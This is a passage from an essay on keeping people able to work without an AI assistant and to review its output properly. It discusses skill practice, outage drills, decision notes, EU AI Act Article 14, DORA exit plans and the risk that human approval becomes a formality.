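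It's clear without an experiment that the query finds changed amounts, but less certain that a small organisation will set up such a check or that anyone will read the result. Even New Zealand's health service failed to keep its main spreadsheet in line with its districts' figures.

### Practice, drills and written reasons

In aviation, regulators require some practice without automation. US rules require airline pilots to practise in a simulator, where they fly departures and arrivals by hand and cope with unreliable airspeed readings. The choice of exercise matters, because the pilots Casner and colleagues tested had more trouble navigating than steering. The charity's bookkeeper should likewise practise working out which payments count as travel, as well as adding them up.

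It is harder to say how often the bookkeeper should practise, but the 1971 study of pilots suggests that four months without practice is too long. Once a quarter, the bookkeeper could work out one month's travel costs without the assistant. If this takes two hours each time, it would cost the charity £160 a year. That is less than the £355 a year that full preparation for losing the assistant would be worth, but full preparation also requires good records.

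Working without AI some of the time may not be enough to preserve a skill. It did not prevent the Polish doctors' decline, although it is uncertain whether AI caused that decline. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI and rotating people between assisted and unassisted tasks. To find out whether this works, researchers would have to spend months following people who practise without AI and people who don't, then give them all the same failure to fix.

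Companies can also rehearse an outage. Netflix, for example, built a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to deal with the problem. The charity could switch off its assistant for a day to see how long staff take to produce the monthly figures, and whether more than one person has the database password in case someone is on leave.

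A drill like this is good evidence of whether people can cope today, but weaker evidence that drills preserve their skill, because the same people might have coped without drills. Staff who know the date can prepare, and if the fault is always the same, they may learn only the steps for that fault. Bainbridge worried most about unusual failures, so the charity should vary the exercise, for example by removing three payments from a copy of the ledger one quarter and renaming a column the next.

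Written records preserve knowledge even when the people who had it leave. Software teams sometimes keep a short note of each important decision, the reasons for it and its consequences. For one of the charity's forty rules, the note might read:

> Rule 17 leaves out hotel bills from Leeds because a donor pays for them separately. Without the rule, we would claim the money twice. The rule needs review when the grant ends in March 2028.

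At ten minutes each, forty such notes would take under seven hours and cost about £133.

Notes can't convey everything, as Naur's compiler example shows. They also go out of date and can then do harm, as the old wiki behind the bad advice at Amazon did. That is a good reason to give each note a review date and someone responsible for it.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to understand the system's "relevant capacities and limitations", watch for faults and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. They must also be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two qualified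 people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

None of this applies yet. The rules for most high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and policing, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In July, the EU postponed them by adopting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules for these uses will now take effect on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in certain products that already have their own EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028.

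An assistant that adds up a charity's travel costs would almost certainly not count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not protect the finance officer even then.

The article requires the measures to be "appropriate and proportionate", but it does not set a minimum time for a review or the share of errors that a reviewer should catch. It also does not specify how a company could show that its overseers are aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, examines how hard this duty would be to enforce. It also argues that the Act's focus on providers, the companies that supply the systems, does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias.

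Suppose a bank buys a system that recommends whether to grant loans. The supplier can explain automation bias in the manual, but the bank decides whether an employee reviews 20 recommendations a day or 200. The Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But even a competent employee can't properly examine 200 applications in eight hours, with less than two and a half minutes for each.

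Making people aware of the risk may not help much by itself. Virk and Liu's participants missed many flaws despite a warning on every task. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which measures at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases did. This evidence suggests that a supplier would do better to change the screen where people make decisions than to add a page about bias to the manual.

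### Exit plans for financial firms

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. If such a firm uses a technology supplier for a critical or important function, it must have a documented exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house. The contract must provide for an adequate transition period. These duties apply whether or not the service uses AI, so they can cover a hosted language model.

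DORA also requires firms to back up their data, and to check and reconcile it when they recover from an incident. Some of the protections for the charity's ledger are therefore compulsory for a bank.

The requirement does not specify how many weeks an adequate transition may take or exactly what counts as a sufficient test. A plan has to allow for a decline in service quality, but the bank can respond only if it notices the decline. A bank could also meet the requirement by planning to switch to a second AI supplier, even if nobody at the bank understands the code the first one wrote.

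An exit plan mainly shortens the wait for a replacement and reduces the cost of moving, but it doesn't necessarily lower the weekly cost of managing until the replacement is ready. To reduce all three, a bank would have to include practice without the AI in its tests.

### When human review is only a formality

Requiring a person to approve an AI's decisions can make a process look safer than it is. Suppose an automatic check catches 50 of every 100 errors, and a company replaces it with an employee who approves almost everything and catches 10. A person now reviews every decision, but 90 errors get through instead of 50.

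Mitchell and colleagues warn that people will increasingly sign off on actions whose consequences they can't anticipate. The reviewer may be blamed for a decision that nobody could have assessed in the time available, while the company can say that a human was in charge. An approval also looks the same in the records whether it took ten minutes or two seconds.

This is a strong objection to treating a reviewer's presence as proof of safety, but a much weaker one to review itself. If the company had kept the automatic check and added the employee, it would have caught at least as many errors as before. Accountability can also help, since Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their accuracy. A reviewer with the authority to stop a system can also prevent harm that no automatic check was designed to find.

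The reviewer needs a real opportunity to say no. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving the job to someone who does not benefit from approval, and dropping targets that reward people for the number of decisions they process. They also suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. That could mean the reviewer is paying less attention, but it could also mean the reviewer has got better at the job.

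Planted errors are a more direct test. Suppose the charity puts 20 wrong totals into practice reports over a year, and the finance officer catches two. If she typically caught half of all errors, the chance of her catching two or fewer would be about 1 in 5,000. The charity would know it needed another safeguard, such as the split by source or the saved comparison.

This test has drawbacks too. Mitchell and colleagues point out that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start trying to score well on the test instead of checking carefully. An officer who learns that planted errors are always round numbers might look for round numbers and miss the card payments. The charity must also keep the planted totals out of its real accounts. Article 14 doesn't require such a test, so a company may be able to comply with it in December 2027 without knowing how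 many errors its reviewers miss.
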